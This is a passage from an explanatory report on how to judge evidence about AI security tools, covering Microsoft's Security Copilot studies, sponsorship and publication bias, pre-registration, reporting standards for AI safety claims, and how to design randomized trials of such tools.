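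Both measures are also surrogates. Analysts may reopen fewer incidents because they got the answer right the first time, or because they trust the assistant and don't look again. An incident may contain fewer alerts because analysts stopped the attack early, or because the attack was small.

### How many analyses could the researchers have run?

The variations in the November 2024 study alone allow three thresholds for use, two limits on the length of an incident and two choices each for the minimum length, the alert categories and the adjustment for time. That makes

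$$3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 48$$

analyses, most of them easy to defend. If a tool does nothing, ten independent analyses have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5% for anyone who can choose among them.

This does not require dishonesty. A researcher may run one analysis, notice that a few odd incidents distort it, and add a sensible filter. With different data, the same researcher might have added a different filter or none. The p-value assumes that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like. Researchers can ensure this by choosing the analysis before they see the data.

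Outsiders know about the 19% only because Microsoft's researchers published the checks that weaken their own results. The company's marketing leaves those checks out. A sales brochure, Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, presents the 68.44% as a result of using Copilot and omits the lower estimate. It also describes the 30% as part of a "sustained improvement that minimizes adversary dwell time" (the time an attacker spends inside a network). The November 2024 study instead measured how long incidents stayed open, and found a statistically significant difference in only the last of its three periods. The product page, Microsoft's *Security Copilot*, gives the 30% without caveat.

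*From Hype to ROI*, an independent paper by Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), cites Microsoft's live-operations research as early evidence of higher productivity but notes that confounding prevents a causal conclusion. The paper also models the economics of using AI models in a security operations center (SOC). It finds that most ways of using them would lose money, after including the time analysts spend checking and redoing the AI's work.

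### Redesigning the study as if it were a trial

Medical researchers make these choices less arbitrary with a method called target trial emulation. They write the protocol for the randomized trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain that, as in a trial, a participant should become eligible, enter a treatment group, and start being followed at the same moment, called time zero. The table applies the method to Security Copilot.

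| Part of the protocol | November 2024 study | Possible redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | At least 200 uses by adopters, and at least 15 incidents before and after adoption | No previous use of Copilot, and at least 15 incidents in the past three months |
| Time zero | Each adopter's first use, with the same date for its match | First day of each month, for firms that start that month and eligible firms that do not |
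| Assignment | Matching on industry, country, segment and product seats | Matching also on analysts, budget, recent breaches and past resolution times |
| Follow-up | From first use to the end of the data | Six months for every firm, including those that stop using Copilot |
| Outcome | Time to resolve incidents that close within 12 hours | Share of all incidents resolved within 12 hours, two days and 30 days |
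| Comparison | Regular users and non-users | All starters and all non-starters, whatever they do later |

The redesign never uses information from after time zero to decide which firms to include. Firms that give up on Copilot still count as starters, and an incident that stays open for a week counts as unresolved at two days instead of being dropped from the data. The redesign could still use difference-in-differences to compare the groups.

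A faulty choice of time zero, the point at which follow-up starts, can change a study's conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which this error produced a hazard ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.64), an apparently large benefit. When researchers analysed the same question as an emulated trial, the ratio was 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the real trial's result.

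Timing may also explain part of the hormone therapy reversal. One influential observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not. Women harmed by the drugs early on were less likely to be among the current users. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, comparing women who started treatment with women who did not, and found an increased risk of heart disease similar to the trial's. A survey of firms that have used an AI tool for a year has the same weakness, because firms that had a bad experience may have cancelled.

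*Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias introduced by the study's own design. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist for reporting each part of the hypothetical randomized trial that a study emulates and how the researchers reproduced that part.

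*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. For the 62 emulations that followed the trial's design more closely, it was 0.83. This is encouraging, but 93% of the emulations concerned drugs, and the review excluded behavioural and educational interventions because they are hard to standardise. An AI assistant that changes how analysts work is more like the excluded interventions than like a drug.

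*Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. In Microsoft's case, the redesign would account for the 200-use threshold and the 12-hour limit, but it would account for a budget increase only if someone had recorded the budgets.

### Later studies using logs and public records

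*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used logs from tens of thousands of Microsoft's own software engineers and estimated that adopters completed 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise. The tools were for programming, not security, but the study had better data on who could have adopted a tool. Its analysis of who adopted one of them, Copilot CLI, covered every engineer in a defined eligible group, including those who never tried it.

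In the same part of the study, engineers who had been proposing at least two code changes a week had 34% higher odds of trying the tool than those who had proposed none. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also review earlier research, in which studies using logs or subscription records found increases ranging from a few percent to over 60%, while randomized field experiments found either a significant increase or no significant change.

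*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) compared how long 498 public security advisories linked to AI coding tools took to pass review with the times for other advisories from the same months. It found no clear difference. The linked advisories took an estimated 2.5 days or so longer, but the interval around that estimate included zero.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an independent study of Project Glasswing, is the closest successor to Microsoft's security studies. It compared the number of flaws disclosed per month in the products of 13 large American organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview and 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using it. Anthropic decided who could have the model, so firms could not buy it after a breach. Mosk repeated the analysis in several ways.

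| Analysis | Change in disclosures with access |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% more |
| The same firms, with a model that uses counts instead of logarithms | About 210% more |
| The same firms from January 2024, allowing for a separate trend at Glasswing firms | About 100% more |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% more |
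| 26 large non-Chinese firms, October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% more |
| A pretend launch in April 2025 | About 3% fewer, not statistically significant |

The pretend launch is a useful check, because a method that found an effect a year before the model existed would be unreliable. The 40% estimate covers only the first two months of access, when the increase over Chinese firms was also smaller, so the shorter period may explain much of the gap. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but unlike the result for reopened incidents, the effect stays large under every reasonable choice.

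It is less clear that the model caused the whole increase. The firms' own teams found about 32 flaws per firm per month after access, up from four, but that accounts for only a third to two fifths of the total rise. Reports from outside researchers roughly tripled, although independent researchers had no access to the model. They may have been using public AI tools on the best-known products, or the publicity around Glasswing may have attracted them. Either would increase disclosures at the 13 organisations without Mythos Preview.

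Mosk also measured exploitation, which is closer to harm. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. It stayed at about 6.5 a month, counting flaws exploited within three months, while disclosures of all flaws rose, so the lower share is not evidence of a large gain in safety. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk notes that any reduction may take longer to appear, since before the launch attackers had already largely developed the exploits they used from April to September 2026.

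Microsoft may have created a similar opportunity to study Security Copilot. In November 2025 it announced that it would add Copilot to Microsoft 365 E5, an expensive business subscription, and that customers not yet using Copilot would receive access in phases over the following months. If the order of the phases was unrelated to how well those customers' SOCs were performing, researchers could compare customers that already had access with customers still waiting. They would have to count every customer that received access, including those that never opened the tool. If Microsoft gave access first to the customers most eager to use it, researchers would again be comparing firms that wanted the tool with firms that did not. Microsoft could have removed this doubt by choosing the order at random, much as it did on a smaller scale in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*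 (2025).

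## Sponsors, unpublished results and pre-registration

Companies that sell AI security tools also pay for much of the research on them. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because it can choose what to compare its product with, which outcome to measure and which studies to publish. Medical researchers have measured how much these choices matter. Their main remedy is pre-registration, which commits researchers to an outcome, a sample and an analysis before they know the results.

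### Choices that favour the sponsor

Suppose analysts need 60 minutes to investigate an alert by hand, 35 minutes with a rival's AI tool and 30 minutes with the sponsor's. A study comparing the sponsor's tool with manual work finds a 50% time saving, while a study comparing it with the rival's finds 14%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who has already decided to get an AI tool needs the second.

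A sponsor can make its product look better by choosing which outcome to report. A seller of multi-factor authentication can cite Microsoft's figure for account takeovers and leave out Marsh's much weaker result for insurance claims. A sponsor can also choose a favourable setting, for example by testing its tool on the kinds of alert that its developers have worked on most.

In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues published *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, a review of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. When a manufacturer had paid for the trial, the overall result favoured that manufacturer's drug 90% of the time.

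The broadest measurement comes from a systematic review by the international network Cochrane. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies report favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored studies do.

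The sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how researchers randomized patients and followed them up, and they were better at blinding. A buyer therefore can't detect this bias just by checking that a study was carefully run. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, which is a good reason to read the results before the summary.

Part of the gap may have causes other than bias. Companies may mainly fund trials of treatments they have good reason to expect to work, and the Cochrane comparison is observational.

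### Results that nobody publishes

In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and colleagues published the best-known measurement of publication bias. They compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. The files include failed trials because companies that want the FDA to approve a drug must tell it about their trials in advance.

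| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All trials | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. The average benefit was 32% larger in the published trials than in the FDA's data. Every drug still did better than a placebo when Turner's team pooled all the FDA's data, so the journals were more misleading about the size of the benefit than about its existence.

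No agency holds a similar file on AI security tools. A vendor could run ten pilots and publish one without anyone outside the company knowing. Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, considered it unfeasible to search the security industry's white papers systematically, because most are marketing material and few appear in journals. Even the industry reports they included did not consistently give a sample size.

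Leaving out failed trials also makes the published results overstate the benefit. Suppose an AI tool really makes analysts 10% faster, and many customers run small trials, each with a standard error of 8 percentage points. A trial will reach statistical significance only if it finds an improvement of about 16% or more. About a quarter of the trials will, and their average estimate will be about 20%. If only those trials are published, readers will think the tool speeds up analysts about twice as much as it does.

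### How many positive findings are false

Some of the published successes will come from tools that do nothing. Suppose 10 of 100 AI security tools work, and each tool gets one study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The table compares the usual 5% false-positive rate with a rate of 20%.

| | 5% false-positive rate | 20% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working tools with a positive result | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
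| Useless tools with a positive result | 4.5 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Share of positive findings that are false | 4.5 / 12.5 = 36% | 18 / 26 = 69% |

With $\pi$ for the share of tools that work, $1-\beta$ for power and $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate, the share of positive findings that are false is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + (1-\beta)\pi}$$

John Ioannidis made this argument famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). By the same arithmetic, a detector with 99% sensitivity can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

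Flexible analysis can easily raise the false-positive rate to 20%. A researcher only has to analyse a useless tool in four or five independent ways and report whichever result shows a benefit. Even a single choice can matter, such as the data filter in Microsoft's study of reopened incidents.

Nobody knows what share of AI security tools work. If half worked rather than a tenth, only 6% of positive findings would be false at the usual false-positive rate, and 20% at the higher rate that flexible analysis produces. If a tenth work, but readers believe only tools that succeed in two independent studies, the false share falls from 36% to about 3%. With flexible analysis in both studies, it falls only from 69% to 36%. A second study does not remove a bias that both studies share, such as comparing well-run adopters with badly run non-adopters.

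### A sponsored trial of an AI agent

Even a randomized trial can leave room for a sponsor's influence. In October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit membership organisation, announced the results of a trial of Dropzone AI's product, an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security work to use the agent or work without it. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, the control group used AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, two established monitoring products. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts.

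| | Access to cloud storage | Failed logins |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with the agent | 45% faster | 61% faster |
| Accuracy with the agent | 97% | 85% |
| Accuracy without it | 86% | 81% |

The study randomly assigned who used the agent, so it avoids healthy-adopter bias. The differences in speed are large, and the study is much better evidence about speed than a customer survey would be.

The accuracy claim is harder to interpret. The Alliance advertises accuracy gains of 22% and 29%, but a rise from 86% to 97% is a relative gain of 13%, and a rise from 81% to 85% is a gain of 5%. Neither the Alliance's announcement nor Virtualization Review explains the mismatch. The larger figures may come from scores against a model answer, and the smaller ones from the share of people who reached the right verdict. If so, Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study*, a company blog post, confuses the two measures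 when it describes analysts as 22–29% "more likely to reach the correct conclusion".

If the smaller figures are shares of people and the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the failed logins runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the agent to 16 points better. For cloud storage, it runs from 2 to 20 points better.

The Alliance also reports that the agent helped people resist fatigue. But according to Virtualization Review, accuracy fell by 12 points from the first alert to the second among people with the agent, and by 5 points among those without it. Completeness, a score for seven key steps of an investigation, fell by 16% with the agent and 29% without. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the web page for the full report, describes this as "maintaining completeness". Only the level of detail in people's written reports held up, and an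 AI agent can easily supply that. Two investigations are also a short test of fatigue, and the second alert may have been harder.

The announcement lists four objective measures and three subjective ones but does not identify a main outcome. A protocol filed in advance would have specified which result to treat as the main one.

It is also unclear who paid for the study. The Alliance describes Dropzone as a corporate member that "supports the project" but has no influence on the content, and doesn't specify what the support was. Dropzone AI (2025) announced the study as both independent and a partnership with the Alliance. The Alliance's own researchers analysed the data, which is a real protection, but it can't undo earlier choices about the study's design. The study used manual work rather than a rival AI agent as the comparator, and it took place in a simulation, although Dropzone's blog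 post claims proof of benefits in "real-world scenarios".

### The withdrawn paper on AI-driven ransomware

Sponsored research can also exaggerate the threat a product is meant to counter. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors were from a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

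The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks from 2023 and 2024. A table in the paper shows that Siegel and colleagues classed eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, from LockBit's 815 to FunkSec's 74, whether or not the attack itself used AI.

The evidence that these groups used AI was also weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the study period. FunkSec is the only one of the eight groups whose cited source describes existing use of AI in its title. Counting only FunkSec's attacks would give 2.6% of the total. That is not a good estimate either, since other groups may have used AI, but it gives an idea of how much the result depended on how groups were labelled.

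In September 2025, Sivesind told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the 80.83%. Security researchers then criticized the paper behind that figure, and MIT Sloan took it down. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes complaints that the method was unclear and that some of the malware discussed had been inactive for years. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper was meant to draw attention to the growing use of AI in attacks, and that a revised version was coming. According to an editor's note on Church's MIT Sloan article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the school removed references to the paper because it was "being updated following recent reviews".

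Techzine also reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Siegel, though an advisory board normally has less power than a board of directors. The paper recommends that defenders use AI to measure cyber risk and cites a Safe Security blog post in support.

Nothing here shows that anyone invented data, and the attack counts may be right. The error was in what was counted, and anyone could have found it by adding up the paper's table.

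### Licences that forbid publishing tests

Some software contracts bar customers from publishing test results. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he published tests in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish such tests without its permission, and other companies adopted similar terms.

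Courts have only partly limited these clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, from using a term that forbade reviews without the company's consent. But the ruling depended on the term's misleading wording, so it did not outlaw restrictions on testing in general.

A later dispute shows why vendors want some protection. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop the testing firm NSS Labs from publishing a poor result for its Falcon product, arguing that NSS had broken its licence terms. The judge refused and NSS published the result. In a 2019 settlement, NSS retracted it and acknowledged that the test was incomplete and that Falcon had not been properly configured.

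A flawed test can unfairly harm a vendor. Letting the vendor check the configuration and publish a reply would address that harm, whereas a ban on publication also suppresses sound tests. Buyers should find out whether a product's licence contains such a ban before they treat a lack of unfavourable reviews as reassuring.

### What outside evaluators may publish

AI laboratories have even more control over evidence about their unreleased models, because nobody else can test these models without permission. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that companies have no common standard for what outsiders may see.

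In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to provide a private version to outside reviewers. OpenAI's outside evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart.

Giving up the veto over publication is the most valuable part of these arrangements, since most of the failed antidepressant trials were never published. A redaction could still remove the most important figure, and a delay could hold back a finding until after a model's release. An agreed scope can also limit what a study finds, as a sponsor's choice of comparator can, because evaluators may be free to publish everything they learn but only on questions the company agreed to. Readers could judge this better if evaluators published the scope at the start and later marked each redaction with a reason.

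Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key parts of the risk assessment were still redacted and that outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. They chose this example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure then available.

### Why vendor research is still necessary

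A reader who ignored all sponsored research would know little about which security measures work. In 2021, Woods and Böhme looked for an answer only in academic studies and concluded that it was "unavailable based on current evidence". Three years later, Woods and Seymour could rank some measures, partly because they included industry reports.

Academic researchers often have to rely on signs of trouble such as infected devices, which a security team may clean up before any harm occurs. Vendors, insurers and brokers hold records of incidents and losses that no university can collect without their help.

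Competing vendors can also check each other's findings. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, BitSight, which scans firms' systems from outside, compared its data with insurance claims held by Marsh. The best predictor of a claim was BitSight's own security score, and the second best was how quickly a firm installed security updates. Update speed also ranked second in a study using data from a competing scanning company, SecurityScorecard. The result on updates therefore deserves more trust than the result on BitSight's score, although both studies were joint projects with Marsh.

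### How pre-registration works

For a vendor that wants outsiders to believe its research, pre-registration is one of the cheapest improvements. For a study of an AI agent that investigates alerts, the researchers would:

1. Write down the question, including the kind of customer, the version of the agent, the comparator, the outcome and the period.
2. Choose one primary outcome and define it so precisely that two people would calculate the same number. An example is the share of alerts that receive a correct verdict within 24 hours, where a panel that doesn't know who used the agent decides which verdicts are correct.
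3. Decide which customers and alerts to include, and how to treat missing data and customers who stop using the agent.
4. Set the sample size and the end date, so that nobody can stop the study on a day when the results look good.
5. Write an analysis plan with the statistical model, the adjustments and any subgroups, and test the code on made-up data.
6. File all of this with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date.
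7. Run the study and log every change to the plan with a date and a reason.
8. Report every registered outcome, including disappointing ones, and label any other analysis as exploratory.

Pre-registration lets readers distinguish a prediction that came true from a pattern researchers noticed afterwards, and it leaves a public record of studies whose results are never published. Researchers can still follow up surprising results.

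Vendors often have the data before they think of the question, which makes any plan they register less convincing, since they may already have looked at the results. They can avoid this problem by registering a plan for next quarter's logs, or by giving some customers' records to an outsider who releases them only after the plan is public.

A registered report goes further by having a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. Neither the researchers nor the journal then has much to gain from a positive finding.

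In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies. But psychologists are unlikely to predict 96% of their results correctly.

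### Whether pre-registration changes results

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public trial registry, opened in 2000.

| Trials published | Registered in advance | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
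| Before 2000 | None | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| From 2000 | All | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry co-sponsorship nor the use of a placebo comparison explained the change. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the primary outcome had not been registered, the researchers could have presented those trials as successes, and the drop from the earlier period would have been much smaller.

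This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other changes could be responsible. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same years, which makes it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and earlier researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. The change is so large that registration and stricter reporting probably account for some of it, but the study can't show how much.

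Registration also fails if nobody compares the published paper with the plan. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine reported their outcomes as planned. The other 58 left out 354 planned outcomes in total and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23.

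A vendor deserves only partial credit for registering a study, because the study report may use a different primary outcome from the one registered. Buyers should ask for the registration and check that the two outcomes match, which usually takes a few minutes.

### Reporting rules for AI studies

Medical journals use checklists to make sure that papers contain what a reader needs. CONSORT covers reports of randomized trials, and SPIRIT covers their protocols. In 2020 an international group published versions for AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, with 14 and 15 extra items. Researchers have to identify the version of the AI system, describe its input data and the skills its users need, explain how its output affects decisions, analyse its errors, and state whether others can access it. Almost all of these requirements would suit a trial of a security tool.

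In 2024 Alexander Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomized trials of medical AI against the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. The median trial covered 90% of the items, but details that outsiders need to repeat a study, such as the algorithm's version and access to its code, were among those most often missing. Only ten trials mentioned using the checklist.

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to AI laboratories' reports on their own models. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Laboratories that follow STREAM explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored the test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people perform on the same test.

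Checklists make a study's weaknesses easier to see, but they can't correct a badly chosen comparator, and they have no effect on studies that are never published.

### Proposals for AI safety research

Two proposals from 2026 would extend these rules to research on the safety of AI models. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) first registered a plan to examine at least 30 papers and has reported a pilot on ten. None cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie did all the coding alone, and with so few papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. In a separate audit, eight influential papers all scored zero for full reporting, which includes publishing failures.

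Navaie would require more evidence for claims with higher stakes. Researchers with an exploratory idea would only have to label it as conjecture, list their uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. Those making an ordinary empirical claim would have to register a plan and report null results. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure would need independent checking, and a claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet the full code of eight principles.

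Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, list each safety claim, the exact system they tested and the conditions of the test. The strength of the claims they could make would depend on how much they disclosed.

| Disclosure | When it applies | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the test materials would not add much risk | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
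| Controlled | Publishing them is too risky, but a confidential panel can examine them | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even a confidential panel cannot examine them | Background only, and never a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release |

The most serious objection is that some test materials are dangerous. Questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon might also help someone build one. Both proposals allow researchers to withhold such material. Navaie adds a committee with outside members, which would have to record who might misuse the material, how much harm it could cause, what precautions are possible and when to reconsider the decision. A public log would show that the restriction exists and who signed it.

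Confidential review needs reviewers with the right knowledge and no ties to the laboratories, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers are scarce. They would exclude anyone who had worked with the laboratory concerned in the past five years and start with at most five papers per conference. That could test the idea but would cover only a small part of the field.

Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. Navaie answers that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. The comparison works well for test results and analysis plans, but less well when an outsider needs the model itself to check a claim. Controlled access is then the only realistic option.

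The third common complaint is that a laboratory may replace a model before a slow review is complete. Much of the extra work would be quick. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would spend minutes on a screening question, and that those with safety claims might spend several hours. Independent replication takes far longer, and Navaie accepts that a laboratory that paid for it alone would fall behind its competitors. The suggested solution is for conferences, funders and regulators to impose the same duties on everyone. Funders would also set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims.

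Laboratories could avoid a conference's rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. This is their weakest answer, because the claims that matter most for a release usually appear in a company's own reports. For example, a rule at NeurIPS would not have affected Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, which did not need a conference's approval.

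There is no evidence yet that either proposal would make safety claims more reliable. Navaie suggests testing this with a pre-registered comparison between projects that follow the code and a control group under existing rules.

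## Running a randomized trial of an AI security tool

Random assignment makes firms that use a tool comparable with firms that don't. Pre-registration can't do this, although it does stop researchers from choosing the most flattering result. Few trials have randomly assigned an AI security tool, and the most detailed one, from Microsoft, measured how quickly and accurately analysts sorted emails, not how often firms suffered breaches.

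Two papers from 2026 offer practical advice on running such trials. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of experiments on how AI affects human performance, in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes AI studies more reliable, but many of them adapt rules that other fields have long used.

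### What to randomize

A trial can assign the tool at random to alerts, analysts, teams or whole firms.

| Unit | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | One SOC supplies thousands, and each analyst works both with and without the tool | Time saved on some alerts also speeds up the others |
| Analysts | Each person works the same way throughout | Colleagues share what they learn from the tool |
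| Teams | The whole workflow can change | Few teams take part, so they may differ a lot by chance |
| Firms | Researchers can count breaches and losses | The trial needs thousands of firms |

Randomizing alerts is the cheapest option, but it can hide part of a tool's benefit. Suppose an alert normally waits 60 minutes for an analyst and then takes 10 minutes to investigate. A tool halves the investigation time for a random half of the alerts. This shortens the queue, so every alert now waits only 40 minutes. Alerts with the tool take 45 minutes in total and the others take 50, so the trial measures a saving of 5 minutes. But every alert took 70 minutes before the tool was introduced, so the actual saving is 25 minutes for alerts with the tool and 20 minutes for the others.

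People can also undermine this design by choosing what goes into the trial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran two trials in which software developers listed their tasks and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers returning from the first trial, and 4% less among new recruits, but the confidence intervals for both groups included zero.

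METR (2026) considers the newer results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also describes holding back important or daunting tasks.

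In an extreme case, AI might shorten half of all tasks by 60% and the rest not at all. If developers withheld every task that AI would shorten, the trial would find no effect.

A security operations center (SOC) can largely prevent participants from holding back tasks because alerts arrive automatically. Software can randomly assign each alert to be handled with or without AI before anyone sees it, and the analysis can include alerts that nobody finished. METR is considering randomizing developers instead of tasks, which would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But people who won't work without AI would be even less likely to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

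Researchers who work inside a SOC may be reluctant to randomize. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university's SOC and studied its use on live tickets for four months. They wanted to disrupt the analysts as little as possible and wrote that controlled experiments "were not feasible". They estimated that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. However, analysts chose when to use it, and the savings were measured against their own estimate of how long the work took by hand. Offering the assistant on a random half of tickets would have avoided both weaknesses, though analysts who had come to rely on it might have objected, as developers in METR's study did.

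### The comparator and blinding

The trial should compare the tool with what a buyer would otherwise use, which may be a rival's AI tool instead of manual work. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described control groups with very different resources, from basic internet search to human experts, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

AI products often come with other improvements, such as a better screen layout. The 33 guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. This isolates the effect of the AI, but a buyer may want to know the effect of the whole product. A trial with three groups can measure both by comparing current practice, the new interface without AI, and the complete product.

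Analysts will nearly always know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they work. But the people who judge the results don't need to know who used AI. The Massachusetts research group Active Site kept this information from its assessors in a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work used in making viruses. Participants had code names, and two coordinators collected their samples and mixed the two groups' samples together before assessment (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

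A security trial could hide which analysts used AI from the panel judging their work by sending it only their verdicts, since the style of a written report might reveal that AI had helped. If the trial measures breaches, investigators also have to search for them equally hard in both groups.

### Contamination by other AI tools

It is usually harder to keep a control group from using AI than from taking a trial drug, because an analyst without the trial's AI tool can open a public chatbot. To prevent this, Active Site supplied laptops and blocked AI sites on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

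Suppose 90% of the analysts assigned to a tool use it, but 20% of the control group use something equally good. The difference in use is 70 percentage points, so the trial will measure only about 70% of the tool's effect. Detecting this smaller effect will take about twice as many participants, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$).

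Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest keeping the groups physically apart, monitoring AI use, and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. However, if analysts at most firms already use a public chatbot, a control group that also uses one is a more realistic comparison than a group barred from other AI. The trial then measures what the specialised product adds.

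### Fixing the model version

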